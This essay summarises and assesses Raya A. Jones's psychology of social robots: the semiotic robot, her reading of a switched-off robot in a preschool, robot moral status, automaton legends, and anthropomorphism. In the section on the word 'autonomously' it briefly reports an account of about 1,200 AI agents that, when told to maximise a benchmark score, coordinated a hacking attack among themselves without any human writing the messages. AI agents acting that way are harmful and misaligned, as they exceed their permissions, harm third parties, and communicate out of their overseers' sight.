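# Raya A. Jones on Personhood and Social Robots

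## Who Raya Jones is and how she studies robots

Raya A. Jones is a psychologist who has made her career at Cardiff University in Wales. She writes about how people talk about robots, imagine them and include them in their relationships, and her main work on the subject is the book *Personhood and Social Robotics*. Personhood here means being someone with a point of view whom other people recognise as such. Engineers in social robotics design machines to keep people company, teach children or help in care homes, and some of these engineers write as though the machines were already persons or soon would be. Jones studies that writing to find out how people come to describe a machine as a person; she does not build robots or run experiments.

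### From Jung to dialogue

Jones studied the psychology of Carl Gustav Jung before she turned to robots. Jung, a Swiss psychiatrist, looked for the workings of the unconscious in symbols that recur across dreams, myths and art. In *Jung, psychology, postmodernity*, Jones (2007) examined how personal meaning emerges in human activity. She compared Jung's answer, which is based on symbols, with that of postmodern psychologists, which is based on people's understanding of themselves. Four years later, Jones and Morioka edited *Jungian and Dialogical Self Perspectives*, a collection that combined Jung's ideas with a newer theory of the self as a kind of conversation. She wrote one chapter with Hubert Hermans, the Dutch psychologist behind that theory, and wrote the *Epilogue* (2011) alone.

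Jones continued her work on Jung while studying robots. In *Narratives of Individuation*, Jones and Gardner collected twelve essays on individuation, Jung's term for becoming whole by integrating the conscious and unconscious parts of oneself. In *Dialogicality and culture of psychology in a study of individuation*, Jones (2020) returned to Jung's account of "Miss X", an American woman whom he treated in 1928 and whose paintings he interpreted. Jones argued that Jung and Miss X had created Miss X's "inner" dialogue together. A later essay in *Culture & Psychology*, *Seeking Reason and Rebirth*, compares Jung's ideas with transhumanism, the movement that aims to overcome ageing and death through technology.

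Jones's profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists a Cardiff doctorate in 1996 and the rank of Reader in Social Sciences, one step below professor, from 1997 onwards. She probably joined the staff in 1997 and became a Reader later, because Routledge's biography for *Jung, Psychology, Postmodernity* describes her as a lecturer in social and developmental psychology, and the biography in another Jungian volume describes her as a senior lecturer. The newest publication on the profile is from 2018, so the profile is not a reliable guide to her current post.

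In Jones's work on robots, the idea of dialogue matters more than Jung does, at least at the start. It goes back to the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who wrote in his study of Dostoevsky that consciousness, and human life with it, is dialogic by nature. On this view, to think is already to answer somebody and to expect an answer back. In *What makes a robot ‘social’?*, Jones (2017) takes her working definition from the social psychologist Ivana Marková, who describes dialogicality as the mental capacity to conceive, create and communicate about social reality in terms of an "I" and an other. Marková adds that it implies responsiveness and responsibility, which Jones glosses as taking a personal stance and having others recognise that one is taking it. A recorded apology for a late train meets neither condition, because nobody is taking a stance through the loudspeaker at that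 moment and no passenger holds the loudspeaker accountable for the apology.

Hermans's theory of the dialogical self describes a self as many "I-positions", or voices, in constant dialogue with one another and with the voices of other people. Suppose a woman is offered a job in another city. As an ambitious engineer she wants it, and as the daughter of a sick father she dreads it. She also keeps arguing in her head with an old friend's remark that she always runs away from things. Hermans would say that her self is the whole argument, including the friend's part in it, rather than any single voice.

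Jones therefore holds that a robot companion would become a significant other for a child only if the child came to experience its voice, meaning a position of consciousness, as distinct from the voices of the people around. Being fond of the robot would not be enough. She also draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that human beings cannot avoid living in a space of ethical questions. Taylor used the term "dialogical action" for the activity through which someone becomes an "I" with a position among others.

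Jones writes that a dialogical space opens between people in conversation, where they make meaning together. In a line from the 2016 book that she quotes in 2017, she says robots "have not yet entered this liminal space – except in human imagination". She compares the difference between a conversation and this space to the difference between looking at someone and making eye contact. An observer can record and analyse the conversation, but she says the space is unobservable and unanalysable. If so, it is hard to see what evidence could ever establish that a robot had entered it.

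### The relational turn

Jones brought these ideas to robotics in "Relationalism through social robotics", a 2013 paper in the *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*. Robots were moving from laboratories into homes and schools, and researchers had begun to ask about long-term relationships between people and machines and their ethics. She called this interest a nascent "relational turn".

The change shows in two definitions that Jones later set side by side. In 1999 the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn defined social robots as embodied agents that recognise each other, have histories and learn from one another. Sociality in this sense is a set of abilities that an engineer can try to build. Ten years later, Hegel and colleagues defined a social robot as a robot plus a "social interface", meaning all the attributes that lead an observer to judge it a partner in interaction. Under this definition,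 a robot is social because of how somebody regards it, and the object of study is the interaction between person and robot.

Something similar had happened in psychology in the 1990s, when many psychologists came to treat the self as a product of relationships. Jones argued in 2013 that roboticists were reproducing the dominant model from that literature, which she labelled "I-You-Me". Roughly, I interact with you and get my sense of "me" from how you treat me. She found the model biased towards what happens between people, where others can see it, over what happens within them. She found the same bias in social constructionism, the school that explains selves by social exchange and language.

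In the 2017 paper, Jones quotes a remark by the roboticist Brian Duffy that shows why such a model appeals to engineers. Duffy wrote in 2006 that if the fake is good enough, people can effectively perceive that robots have intentionality, consciousness and free will. This doesn't depend on what the robot is like on the inside. In 2014 Duffy and a sociologist co-author went further, and argued that engineers must clarify what a self is before they can put one in a machine. They took their definition from symbolic interactionism, a sociological tradition in which selves form through exchanges with others.

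Jones did not want to return to a psychology of isolated individuals. She proposed that perspectives she grouped as "ecological relationalism" could make up for what both sides miss. The 2017 paper gives some idea of what that might involve. In it she turns to James Gibson, the psychologist of perception who coined "affordance" for a possibility of action that surroundings offer to a creature able to use it. She had been adapting Gibson's idea to language and symbols since a 1999 paper.

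By 2017 she was making a related criticism of sociologists and anthropologists of technology, many of whom work with or against actor-network theory. The theory, associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, counts an object as an actor when it makes a difference to what happens. Latour's example is the speed bump, which enforces a speed limit as a police officer would, without resembling one. Jones grants that robots are agents in this limited sense, including RUBI, the preschool robot whose switched-off appearance she reanalysed. She worries that scholars who stop there lose sight of the people involved, who, unlike speed bumps, have points of view.

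### The 2016 book and the semiotic robot

Jones dates *Personhood and Social Robotics* to 2016, but its entry in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research lists it as published in November 2015. The book examines how writing centred on technology "constructs machines as us", in the publisher's phrase, and how human beings feature in that writing. According to the publisher, researchers in human-robot interaction, who study and design the ways people and robots interact, have drawn mostly on psychologists' descriptions of the mechanisms at work when two people meet face to face. Jones argues that this is leading them unknowingly into an old impasse in psychology, the "science vs. art" debate. Roughly, a psychologist can look for the causes of behaviour, as a natural scientist would, or interpret what people mean by what they do, somewhat as a critic reads a novel.

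The 2017 paper illustrates the impasse with a robot arm built by Dominey and Warneken. The arm had a two-finger gripper, followed spoken commands and took turns with a human partner at placing the pieces of a wooden puzzle. Dominey and Warneken presented its success as proof that the mental process thought to underlie shared intentions can be turned into algorithms. Thompson and colleagues replied that they had misunderstood the concept. Dominey and Warneken were looking for what causes cooperation to be possible, whereas philosophers who discuss shared intentions want to know what makes an act social at all. Jones leans towards the philosophers' question, which building a better robot would not answer.

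The book has ten chapters. The first two, "Problematizing Personhood Differently" and "Means to Meaning", are followed by a chapter on the semiotic robot hypothesis and then "The Relationship Machine". The fifth chapter's title names three voices in the field: the pragmatic engineer, the "technocentric visionary" and the inquisitive scientist. The sixth chapter is on rhetoric and right action ahead of robot nannies, and the seventh is "Subversions of Subjectivity". The eighth chapter's title, "Chronotope Shifts in the Uncanny Valley", combines Bakhtin's word for how a story binds time to place with the roboticists' name for the unease that an almost-human figure provokes. The last two chapters are "Narrativity of the Act and the New Ontology" and "Futures in the Present Tense".

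Jones has carried the semiotic robot further into her later work than any of these other ideas. Jones (2017), in *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton*, quotes the book's statement of it. The robot that people talk about is a semiotic object, a thing made of meanings, and it has "semiotic properties that are not reducible to the machine's technical properties", nor can the technical properties be reduced to the meanings. A film-maker, for example, can change what the word "robot" calls to mind without changing any machine. Jones adds that the talked-about robot exists only because people talk about it, unless the speaker is referring to a robot that exists.

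Jones likens the semiotic robot to a centre of gravity that draws many kinds of stories towards it. Her account differs from a Jungian one in the order of events. Jungians who write of "cultural complexes" suppose that an archetype, an inherited pattern of the mind, comes first and that a community's images and feelings gather round it. Jones supposes that the talk comes first and that, with enough of it, a core figure such as the humanlike robot forms. She calls this a hypothesis, though it works more as a starting assumption than as a testable prediction. The same order appears in *Seeking Reason and Rebirth*, where the theme of rebirth is a trough that many separate stories have worn into the landscape by drifting the same way, rather than the source of those stories.

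Jones has since written about the subject for wider audiences. In the handbook chapter *Human-Robot Relationships*, Jones (2018) expects robots to challenge conventional assumptions about personhood, identity and the moral status of machines (whether they matter morally for their own sake). She suggests that a social model of selfhood, in which relationships constitute identity, can help people adapt. Her article for general readers, *Lessons on robots from the book that inspired Blade Runner*, published by the World Economic Forum, discusses Philip K. Dick's novel, in which empathy separates people from androids.

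### What counts as a social robot

Jones uses "social robot" for a physically embodied intelligent system that enters people's social spaces, in the community or at home. This definition excludes programs without a body, including chatbots and Jones's own examples, automated response systems and search engines. Whether a robot enters a social space depends on people's experience rather than on the building it is in. A robot nurse might enter a patient's social space, but a robot surgeon or janitor in the same hospital will not.

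Strictly speaking, Jones also excludes labour-saving appliances from the category of social robots, but she concedes that people do not keep to this distinction. Sung and colleagues found owners in American households giving their robot vacuum cleaners names, genders and personalities. In her other 2017 paper, Jones defines social robots a little differently, as embodied intelligent systems capable of interacting with humans, which emphasises what the machine can do.

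The requirement of a body is the weaker part of the definition. If people's experience is what makes a robot social, a body should matter only so far as it changes that experience. Jones herself mentions ELIZA, an early conversation program with no body, which people treated like a person. The requirement makes more sense as a way to limit what she studies, since the humanlike machines of legend and film nearly always have bodies.

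### Reading for what is missing

Jones's method is close reading, which she likens to the philosopher Jacques Derrida's deconstruction. She looks for meaningful gaps in a body of writing, and finds that this one leaves out the psychological complexity of human action. Her treatment of a short 2009 article by Diocaretz and van den Herik is typical. They wrote that a patient's relationship with a care robot involves "inherent trust in order to build love and friendship". Jones observes that people do trust machines, in that they count on them to work, and do love objects, in that they grow attached to them. But trust that builds love and friendship goes beyond both of these senses. Describing the relationship this way presents the robot as something that might love and trust the patient back, without any change in its engineering.

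She treats the phrase "working together" in the same way. In a survey of human-robot interaction, Goodrich and Schultz define interaction as working together to accomplish a goal, and they have in mind tasks such as finding survivors after a disaster. The phrase is harmless there because the task lies outside both the operator and the machine. With a companion robot, the interaction is itself the task, so saying that person and robot work together implicitly casts the robot as a partner in conversation.

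Readings like these can show that a way of speaking exists and what it lets a writer assume, but not how many readers go along with the shift from machine to friend. Jones does not try to count them. That would take a study such as Straub's, which Jones cites. Straub put an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in an Austrian café and documented how visitors behaved with it. When a hidden operator made it fully interactive, visitors appeared to give the robot an identity of its own and to forget that a person was behind it.

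Jones occasionally makes a claim that calls for this kind of evidence. She writes that, outside certain intellectual enclaves, extending agency to a robot "still goes against the grain", and she supports this with a remark by Wittgenstein about how the word "believe" works. Straub's café visitors, who appear in the same paper, are at least a reason to want a survey on this point.

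## A switched-off robot in a preschool, and the idea of robot persons

The remark that robot agency goes against the grain comes from a scene that Jones reinterprets at length in the 2017 paper. In a Californian preschool, a two-year-old offers a toy pizza to a robot that will not start, and an adult thanks him on the robot's behalf. *When a robot is social* (Alač, Movellan and Tanaka, 2011) had presented the scene as an example of a machine becoming a social actor. Jones accepts almost all of its description but reaches the opposite conclusion about the robot.

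### The RUBI project

RUBI was a plump robot about three feet tall, covered in bright yellow cloth, with a head, two arms and a touch screen. It had cameras for eyes, and a reader in its right hand detected radio tags hidden in toys. Roboticists at the University of California San Diego built it to find out how interactive computers might help teach toddlers. Fumihide Tanaka and Javier Movellan set up the study. The fieldwork ran from 2004 to 2007, according to Tanaka's current laboratory at the University of Tsukuba.

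The team took RUBI into the university's own preschool, along with QRIO, a small humanoid made by Sony. Movellan told the childcare magazine Nursery World, in *Research: Toddlers bond with robots*, that RUBI's main goal was to teach, whereas QRIO was more like a child and the children treated it as one. The project's best-known result comes from *Socialization between toddlers and robots* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007), which followed a class through 45 sessions with QRIO over more than five months. The quality of the interaction rose for 27 sessions. It fell quickly over the next 15, after the team had reprogrammed the robot to behave predictably, and recovered in the last three, when the robot had its full repertoire back. By then, Tanaka and colleagues wrote, the children treated it "as a peer rather than as a toy".

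However, researchers sometimes directed the robots from a small room behind a one-way screen, and Alač and colleagues never saw these operators reveal themselves at the end of a session. On those days, a toddler who made friends with a robot was partly responding to a hidden adult.

Morana Alač, who studies communication and science at the same university, filmed the team's visits for more than two years. She chose to analyse two occasions when things had gone wrong because she reasoned that a breakdown exposes effort that nobody notices when the robot is working properly.

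### Greg and the toy pizza

On the first of these occasions, RUBI's batteries were too low to run its two computers, so the team decided to use the visit for practice. A week earlier, the toddlers had done badly at a give-and-take game in which a picture of a toy appears on RUBI's screen, the child puts that toy in the robot's right hand, and RUBI thanks the child. The lead researcher and the teacher wanted to get the children used to the toys.

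The two adults sat on the floor facing each other, with two girls standing next to them and RUBI behind the researcher's back. The teacher showed the girls a plastic pizza and explained that it looked like a pizza but wasn't real. Then Greg came in. He had just turned two and was older than the girls. He watched the group, glanced at RUBI, and put his hands on the pizza the teacher was holding. She asked whether he wanted it. He took his hand away and looked at the robot again.

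The teacher, probably thinking that Greg was interested in the researcher, passed the pizza to him. Greg grabbed it, ignored her prompt to say thank you, and took a step towards RUBI. The researcher, who had been following the boy's eyes, leaned over, took the robot's hand and waved it. Greg gave the pizza to the robot, and the researcher said "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice. He kept moving the robot for the rest of the session while all three children put toys in its hand.

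Jones writes at one point that the teacher was the first to say thank you. In the account by Alač and colleagues, the researcher says it first and the teacher repeats it. The mistake barely weakens Jones's argument, because the teacher had already tried to get Greg to say thank you.

### Who was acting?

Alač and colleagues ask whether the researcher, Greg (whose gaze the researcher was following) or the robot was waving and talking. They answer that the agency was spread across all three. The adults had given up on using the robot that day, and a silent toddler drew it back into the interaction without anyone planning it. In this way RUBI turned "from a nonfunctioning object into an actor", which they insist they mean literally. They also resist comparing RUBI to a puppet, because Greg had met it when it was working and brought that experience to the encounter.

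Their second episode had the opposite outcome. The team expected critics to complain that a preschool is too messy a place to measure what a robot does, so the researcher tried to remove his own influence. He sat between two small, nearly identical robots and pretended to read a children's book. A hidden operator could make one robot move and giggle, while the other stayed still. The toddlers came in excited, pointing at the robots and calling to him to look, but he would not join in. Gradually they stopped looking too. One girl stood behind him, where she could watch the robot without him seeing her. Eventually the children left.

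Toddlers stayed interested in RUBI without power when adults played along, but lost interest in a moving robot when the adult would not. The contrast is suggestive, but the two sessions involved different robots and different children, and the team itself concluded that the researcher's silence, which made everybody uncomfortable, was itself an intervention. Even without these problems, the contrast would show that adults' involvement keeps a robot socially alive for toddlers, which Jones could also say.

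In Jones's reading, the people in the room are in dialogue with each other and RUBI "remains a voiceless thing". She pays most attention to what the adults do to Greg with words. When the teacher asks, "Greg wanted it? Yeah?", she is attributing an intention to him and inviting him to accept it. He resists her by taking his hand away. When he seizes the pizza, he takes something the adults seemed to care about, and when the researcher picks up RUBI's hand, the researcher gains control of what Greg cares about. Jones calls the robot an instrument of power for both the child and the adults. The pretence did not give RUBI a point of view, just as Greg's gesture did not turn the plastic into real pizza.

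Jones admits that she can't easily tell what was going on without hearing the voices or seeing whether Greg smiled. Alač had the video and two years in the classroom, so she was better placed to judge mood and motive. But they disagree mostly about what should count as an actor. Alač and colleagues use the term for whatever the group treats as an actor in its conduct, while Jones reserves it for someone who could have a say. Jones has good reason to object to their calling RUBI an "interlocutor", since the word means a speaker. She is less convincing when she says that Greg did nothing he couldn't have done with an ordinary doll, because she later grants that, after his earlier visits with RUBI, he might well have expected it to come to life.

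### One action makes room for the next

Jones uses Gibson's idea of affordances, or possibilities for action, to explain how RUBI could look like a participant without having a voice. RUBI's hand can move, so it affords waving to any able-bodied person, whether or not anyone notices. The psychologist Alan Costall added "canonical" affordances, which depend on convention, and by convention people play make-believe with dolls and humanlike figures. Jones adds "indexical affordance", her own term for a thing's capacity to stand for something else. The plastic pizza can represent a real one, and RUBI's shape lets it represent somebody.

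All of these possibilities were there while RUBI sat ignored behind the researcher. What set the scene going was a chain of human actions:

1. Greg looks at RUBI, which gives the researcher something to respond to.
2. The researcher waves RUBI's hand, which makes the robot a thing that he and Greg are both attending to, and gives Greg somebody to offer the pizza to.
3. Greg offers it, which gives the researcher an occasion to say thank you.

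Jones calls these affordances autopoietic, or self-creating, because each action creates the opening for the next. The robot and the pizza are necessary, but the people's actions make dialogue possible. If Greg had never glanced across the room, nobody would have waved RUBI's hand, even though it would have been just as easy to wave.

Latour's speed bump needs no such chain, since it slows a driver even when nobody else is on the road. The children also did things around RUBI that they would not otherwise have done, but Jones finds the robot's part in the classroom's moral order less direct than that of, say, a seatbelt alarm, which keeps sounding until the driver complies. RUBI was available for whatever the teacher wanted to teach.

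She also imagines a road closed by a barrier and another blocked by a fallen tree. For Gibson the two are alike, because a large animal can see that it can't get past either. For Latour they differ, because only the barrier enforces a rule. Neither account covers what the teacher was trying to teach Greg, which was how to answer another person. A driver can't be rude to a barrier, but Jones writes that if a robot really entered the social realm, people would care whether it liked them and would feel rude if they didn't thank it.

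### What the criterion demands

Jones concludes from this that a robot will arguably be truly social only when it "autonomously and inescapably partakes in dialogical action". She leaves open whether engineers could use this as a benchmark and says future machines with dialogical selves are not her concern.

Elsewhere in the paper, Jones states that the dialogical quality of a social act "cannot be translated into algorithms". Read strictly, this means that no computer could ever meet the criterion. But she was answering Tanaka and Movellan's 2006 claim that a circuit with a few switches, resistors and capacitors could provide an index of how well a social interaction was going. Perhaps she means only that no engineer can install dialogicality as a component. Adults draw Greg into it by treating him as someone with intentions, and a machine might conceivably acquire it the same way, though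 Jones does not say so. She writes that robots would have to possess dialogicality "(somehow)" and does not elaborate.

Jones also doesn't apply the criterion to conversational AI, which her definition of a social robot excludes because it has no body. Her terms can still be applied to the systems of 2026, but this is an inference from her work.

The word "autonomously" rules out RUBI, since even a working RUBI depended on operators. Current systems are much more autonomous. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude has taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a more alarming case in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He says that some 1,200 AI agents with orders to maximise a benchmark score built a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages, none written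 by a person, to coordinate a hacking attack.

The word could also mean that the stance has to be the system's own. Suleyman would deny that Claude's is. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that sets out the values it should have, and he calls its talk about its moral status "a predictable outcome of these training choices". This seems right as a point about evidence. But training can't be enough to disqualify a stance, because then the teacher's coaching would disqualify Greg's. Greg, however, could pull his hand away. The equivalent for a model would be to refuse a position its training had given it, but an observer would struggle to show that the refusal did not also come from training.

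"Inescapably" is a stronger requirement, and it echoes Taylor's inescapable space of ethical questions. Greg hardly speaks in the scene, but the adults respond to his silence as a move in the conversation. A chatbot waiting for a prompt is not keeping silent in that way. Its operator can also delete a conversation or start a fresh copy that has no record of what the last one promised. An agent that works for days and keeps a memory comes closer to meeting the requirement, but it stays in the conversation only as long as somebody leaves it running.

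A system that takes its turn fluently can "partake in dialogical action" only if others also recognise it as taking a stance and hold it to that stance. Some of this recognition already exists. In a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 people in the United States, cited in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. People are less ready to hold such systems answerable. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, imagine a care robot that gives an old woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather. She falls ill, and her family complains to the company, which points to small print saying that users rely on the robot at their own risk. It would be odd for the family to demand an apology from the robot.

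### Respect for robots

Some roboticists and philosophers have asked for more than social agency. Jones quotes Christopher Ramey, who in 2006 urged his readers to regard social robots "as beings worthy of respect" and to expect the same in return. That year, Karl MacDorman and Stephen Cowley proposed that the field aim at "the creation of an artificial person", defining "person" without presuming human superiority. They suggested long-term relationships as the benchmark.

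Ramey's view is closer to Jones's than it first appears. He wants human and android to meet as "I" and "you", each able to open up a new world for the other, and a machine that could do that would probably satisfy her criterion. She objects that he assumes such androids will arrive and goes straight to the etiquette. Her criterion also doesn't break MacDorman and Cowley's rule against speciesism, since it mentions no species. But she would not consider a long relationship enough if only one party had a voice.

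The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued instead for a "social-relational" justification of moral consideration in *Robot rights?*, a 2010 article that Jones cites. On this view, a robot's claim to moral consideration can rest on how people and robots relate, and nobody has to establish first what the robot is like inside. Nyholm and colleagues describe this as one of the two main approaches in the debate. The other is to look for morally relevant properties that a robot might have, imitate or represent.

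They also report a 2022 argument by Aimee van Wynsberghe that challenges the relational approach. She holds that a robot cannot truly reciprocate and only uses the appearance of reciprocity to gain acceptance, so the relationship is founded on deception. If moral consideration rests on relationships, a manufacturer could then create moral claims by faking affection well. The preschool case raises another worry. The toddlers lost interest in the moving robot after a grown-up had ignored it for a while, and it would be strange if the robot's moral standing had disappeared during the same session. A relationalist can reply that relationships are deeper and more lasting than one session's attention. This reply works better for the toddlers than for Jones's example of American soldiers who held funerals for broken drones that had helped keep them alive. The soldiers were deeply attached to the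 drones, which were not even built for social interaction.

Jones's criterion does not settle who matters morally, because it is a test of social agency. By her own account, a two-year-old like Greg "has yet to grow into this space of dialogical action", yet nobody concludes that it would be all right to hurt him. A child who will never grow into it counts just as much, so Greg's potential cannot be the reason he counts. The simpler explanation is that he can suffer. If so, a machine might fail Jones's test and still matter morally, and one could conceivably pass it and feel nothing. Jones does not draw this conclusion, but her description of Greg leads to it.

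People can be careful with a robot for its own sake or for someone else's. Early in the QRIO project, some of the children cried when the robot fell over. The researchers advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry, since the fall couldn't damage it. The teachers instead taught them to be careful with the robot, because otherwise the children might learn that pushing each other over was acceptable. This reason concerned only the children, and it would have applied even if the robot had no inner life. Kant defended kindness to animals on similar grounds. The toddlers who cried, however, may have felt sorry for QRIO itself. An observer who saw only the gentle handling could not have told the two motives apart, so careful treatment of a robot is poor evidence that people grant it moral status.

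The same question arises in a current dispute about AI systems without bodies. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), does not apply to ordinary frustration or dark creative themes. The concern is at least partly for the model's sake. Suleyman quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" and thinks caution is warranted. Suleyman replies that AIs are not conscious and feel nothing, and that a model trained to believe its welfare matters may be impossible to control.

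## The humanlike machine in legend, fiction and news

Most people know humanlike machines from stories rather than from meeting one. In *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton*, Jones asks whether these stories have anything in common beyond the image of such a machine. The earliest story she could find is in a book of teachings by the Taoist sage Lieh Tzu, which she dates to about 350 BC.

### Four stories about artificial people

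An artificer named Yen Shih brings King Mu what looks like a man, walking briskly and moving its head up and down. When Yen Shih touches its chin, it sings in tune, and when he touches its hand, it strikes poses in perfect time. Near the end of the show it flirts with the ladies of the court, and the angry king wants Yen Shih killed. Yen Shih saves himself by pulling the automaton apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint. He puts it back together, and it works as well as before. The delighted king wonders aloud whether human skill can equal the Creator's.

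Lieh Tzu's fables taught philosophy, though this one sounds like praise for engineering. Jones cites Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, who read it as a declaration that everything, including human behaviour, has a natural explanation, and that neither a person nor the universe needs a conscious controller. Jones notes that the story leaves out the fact that nobody can take a living creature apart and bring it back to life by reassembling it.

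In the Jewish folklore of Central Europe, rabbis make a golem out of clay and bring it to life by magic to help their people in troubled times, with disastrous results. The Talmud describes Adam himself as a golem, a shapeless mass, before he received his soul. Only God can give a soul, so whoever makes a golem is competing with God and ends up with a body without a soul. King Mu compared a maker's skill to the Creator's as a compliment, but in the golem tradition the same comparison would be an accusation.

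Ovid's Pygmalion disapproves of how the women around him live, so he carves a woman out of ivory. He falls in love with the statue and marries her after Venus brings her to life. In their 2014 history of robotic creatures, Oh and Park treat this myth as the high point of empathy between humans and such creatures in fiction. Jones finds no empathy in it. Ovid gives the statue no name (a later writer seems to have supplied "Galatea"), and she has no voice and no identity beyond what her maker wanted in a woman, so by the standard Jones applied to RUBI, she is not someone Pygmalion can talk to.

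The word "robot" entered science fiction in 1921 with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, about soulless artificial workers who revolt. Čapek's brother coined the word. In Czech, *robota* means serf labour, a system that ended in 1848 and that people around the brothers probably still remembered. Isaac Asimov, who disliked stories of machines rising up, later imagined robots ruling the world benignly. Jones remarks that if Čapek had imagined this, his brother would probably not have suggested the word. The Japanese adopted it without its overtones of servitude, and they already had a tradition of puppets used in Shinto festivals.

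### Why Jones hesitates to call the robot an archetype

These stories don't meet Jung's test for an archetype, though Jones admits that it is tempting to see one ancient image behind them. Jung wrote that an image counts as archetypal when the historical record shows it "in identical form and with the same meaning". The stories differ in meaning, and arguably in form as well, since a clay servant and an ivory bride are not much alike. The robot of modern science fiction is also hard to count as an archetype because writers created it deliberately and could draw on known legends and literary classics.

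In the same passage, however, Jung described a range of cases, from people consciously taking an image from a tradition to the image arising spontaneously where no tradition could have supplied it, with every mixture in between. Jones concludes that the robot fails Jung's test only if "archetype" means strictly the spontaneous kind. She also concedes that a variety of conscious meanings doesn't refute Jung, because he thought the same unconscious dynamics could repeatedly revive a motif, whatever its tellers had in mind. This concession weakens her argument more than she acknowledges, because if differences in meaning count against an archetype under Jung's test but his theory can also explain them away, no collection of legends will settle whether the robot is an archetype.

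Jones's own explanation, the semiotic robot hypothesis, starts from talk and storytelling, whereas Jung believed that people inherit archetypes much as they inherit the structure of their bodies. If the humanlike machine is an inherited pattern, it should appear even where nobody has heard of one, whereas storytelling should spread it through contact between peoples and change it along the way. Čapek fits the storytelling explanation well, since he spent most of his adult life in a city associated with the golem. Yen Shih's automaton is harder to place, and Jones traces no route from it to Europe. But she also observes that such legends are unlikely to be older than machines, and skilled craftsmen in more than one country could have thought of a figure that moves by itself without inheriting the image or borrowing the story.

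Jones asks whether Jung's "archaic man", the ancient layer that he thought every civilised person still carries, can survive posthumanism. In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, Coeckelbergh (2021) describes posthumanism as theory that rejects putting humans at the centre of the world and extends moral concern to animals and perhaps to robots. Jones uses the word more loosely, for critical writing about the outlooks and ways of life that come with new technologies, and she finds three themes in it. The first is how technology changes people's understanding of the world and of themselves. Jung's theory is compatible with this, because archaic man could carry his archetypes into a new worldview. The second is the prediction that human existence itself will change, as in Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans will transcend biology. This would make Jung's model redundant even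 if it had been right, since it grounds the psyche in the body. The third is the effect of present-day devices on individual lives, which psychotherapists already deal with.

### Reactive, proactive and projective

Jones later returned to the question of why the humanlike machine keeps reappearing. In *Projective anthropomorphism as a dialogue with ourselves* (2022; published online in 2021), she introduces the term "projective anthropomorphism" for an unconscious bias towards expecting robots to have humanlike characteristics, and distinguishes it from two better-known forms of anthropomorphism.

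Reactive anthropomorphism is an involuntary response to a machine as if it were human. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, responded this way when she visited Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT and met Cog, a robot that had a face, made eye contact and followed her movements. She knew that Cog was a machine but had to fight an instinct to treat "him" as a person. Proactive anthropomorphism is the designer's deliberate choice of humanlike features. A team at the University of Hertfordshire gave Kaspar, a talking robot for autistic children, the simplified face of a boy. The designers of Leka, another robot for autistic children, chose a small sphere that flashes happy expressions when a child gets a task right.

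Jones puts these two forms at opposite ends of one dimension. Both involve a particular machine, or a picture or design of one. Projective anthropomorphism is about what people imagine and say whether or not there is a machine to react to, so she gives it a separate dimension that crosses the first. She doesn't explain what it would mean to be high or low on it. The first dimension is only loosely a scale, because Turkle and Cog's engineers were doing different things, and a single robot can involve both.

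Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, separate the two more cleanly, using "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities that a user perceives and "anthropomimesis" for those that a developer designs in. They do this partly so that people can decide who is responsible when a humanlike robot does harm. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody in the field had attempted this before. They don't cite Jones, whose distinction between reactive and proactive forms is close to theirs. Bhatti and Robert had complained in 2023, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, that researchers were failing to distinguish a robot's design from people's response to it. Other researchers do not appear to have taken up or criticised Jones's term "projective anthropomorphism".

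### A species draws itself

Psychologists use "projection" in several senses. In Freud's account, a man who cannot bear to know he is envious sees envy in his colleagues and so avoids seeing it in himself. In Jung's account, seeing envy in a colleague can help him discover his own, if he recognises that he put it there. Jones reports the view of Baumeister and colleagues that there is good evidence for projection as an error in judging others, but little for Freud's theory that it serves as a defence. Melanie Klein added "projective identification", in which someone imagines putting an unwanted part of the self into another person. Taipale (2026) notes in *Potential communications* that some scholars doubt whether one term should cover the many interpretations of Klein's idea.

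In each of these cases someone can misjudge another person, whereas a projective test offers only an inkblot, an ambiguous picture or a blank sheet. The psychologist reads the response for what it reveals about whoever gave it. Jones takes her model from these tests, particularly the House-Tree-Person test, in which people draw those three things freehand. She writes that it is as if somebody had set our species the task of drawing "Human" and we had come up with a humanlike automaton.

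Turkle had compared robots to Rorschach inkblots, onto which people project their own concerns. Jones rejects the comparison because a robot is not neutral. People see different things in the same inkblot (Jones sees two people in red turbans in the second Rorschach plate), but a robot has a definite appearance and programmed mannerisms. A robot also responds to people. Paro, a robot seal, behaves differently depending on whether someone strokes it gently or roughly. People also meet a robot with cultural associations already in mind. Jones is less interested in what one person sees in one robot than in why human beings make robots at all.

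The drawing test suits the legends better than it suits Jones's definition of projective anthropomorphism as a bias in what people expect, because an expectation can be mistaken and a drawing can't. Also, a clinician can compare different patients' drawings, but there is no second species whose drawings we could compare with ours. Cultures could be compared, and Jones mentions differences between Japan and the United States but leaves them for later work.

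Her most familiar example comes from the news. In 2017 journalists wrote headlines warning that robots would take people's jobs, and in 2018 they wrote headlines promising that robots would create new ones. Both kinds of article often carried pictures of humanoids, although a humanoid body is impractical for many kinds of workplace automation. Jones accepts that journalists choose these pictures deliberately, because readers recognise them, but she thinks the choice sustains a deeper process of making meaning. The practical need for a picture may be enough to explain the choice, since payroll software is hard to illustrate and a humanoid at a desk gets the idea across at once. Jones would reply that this doesn't explain why readers find the image so natural.

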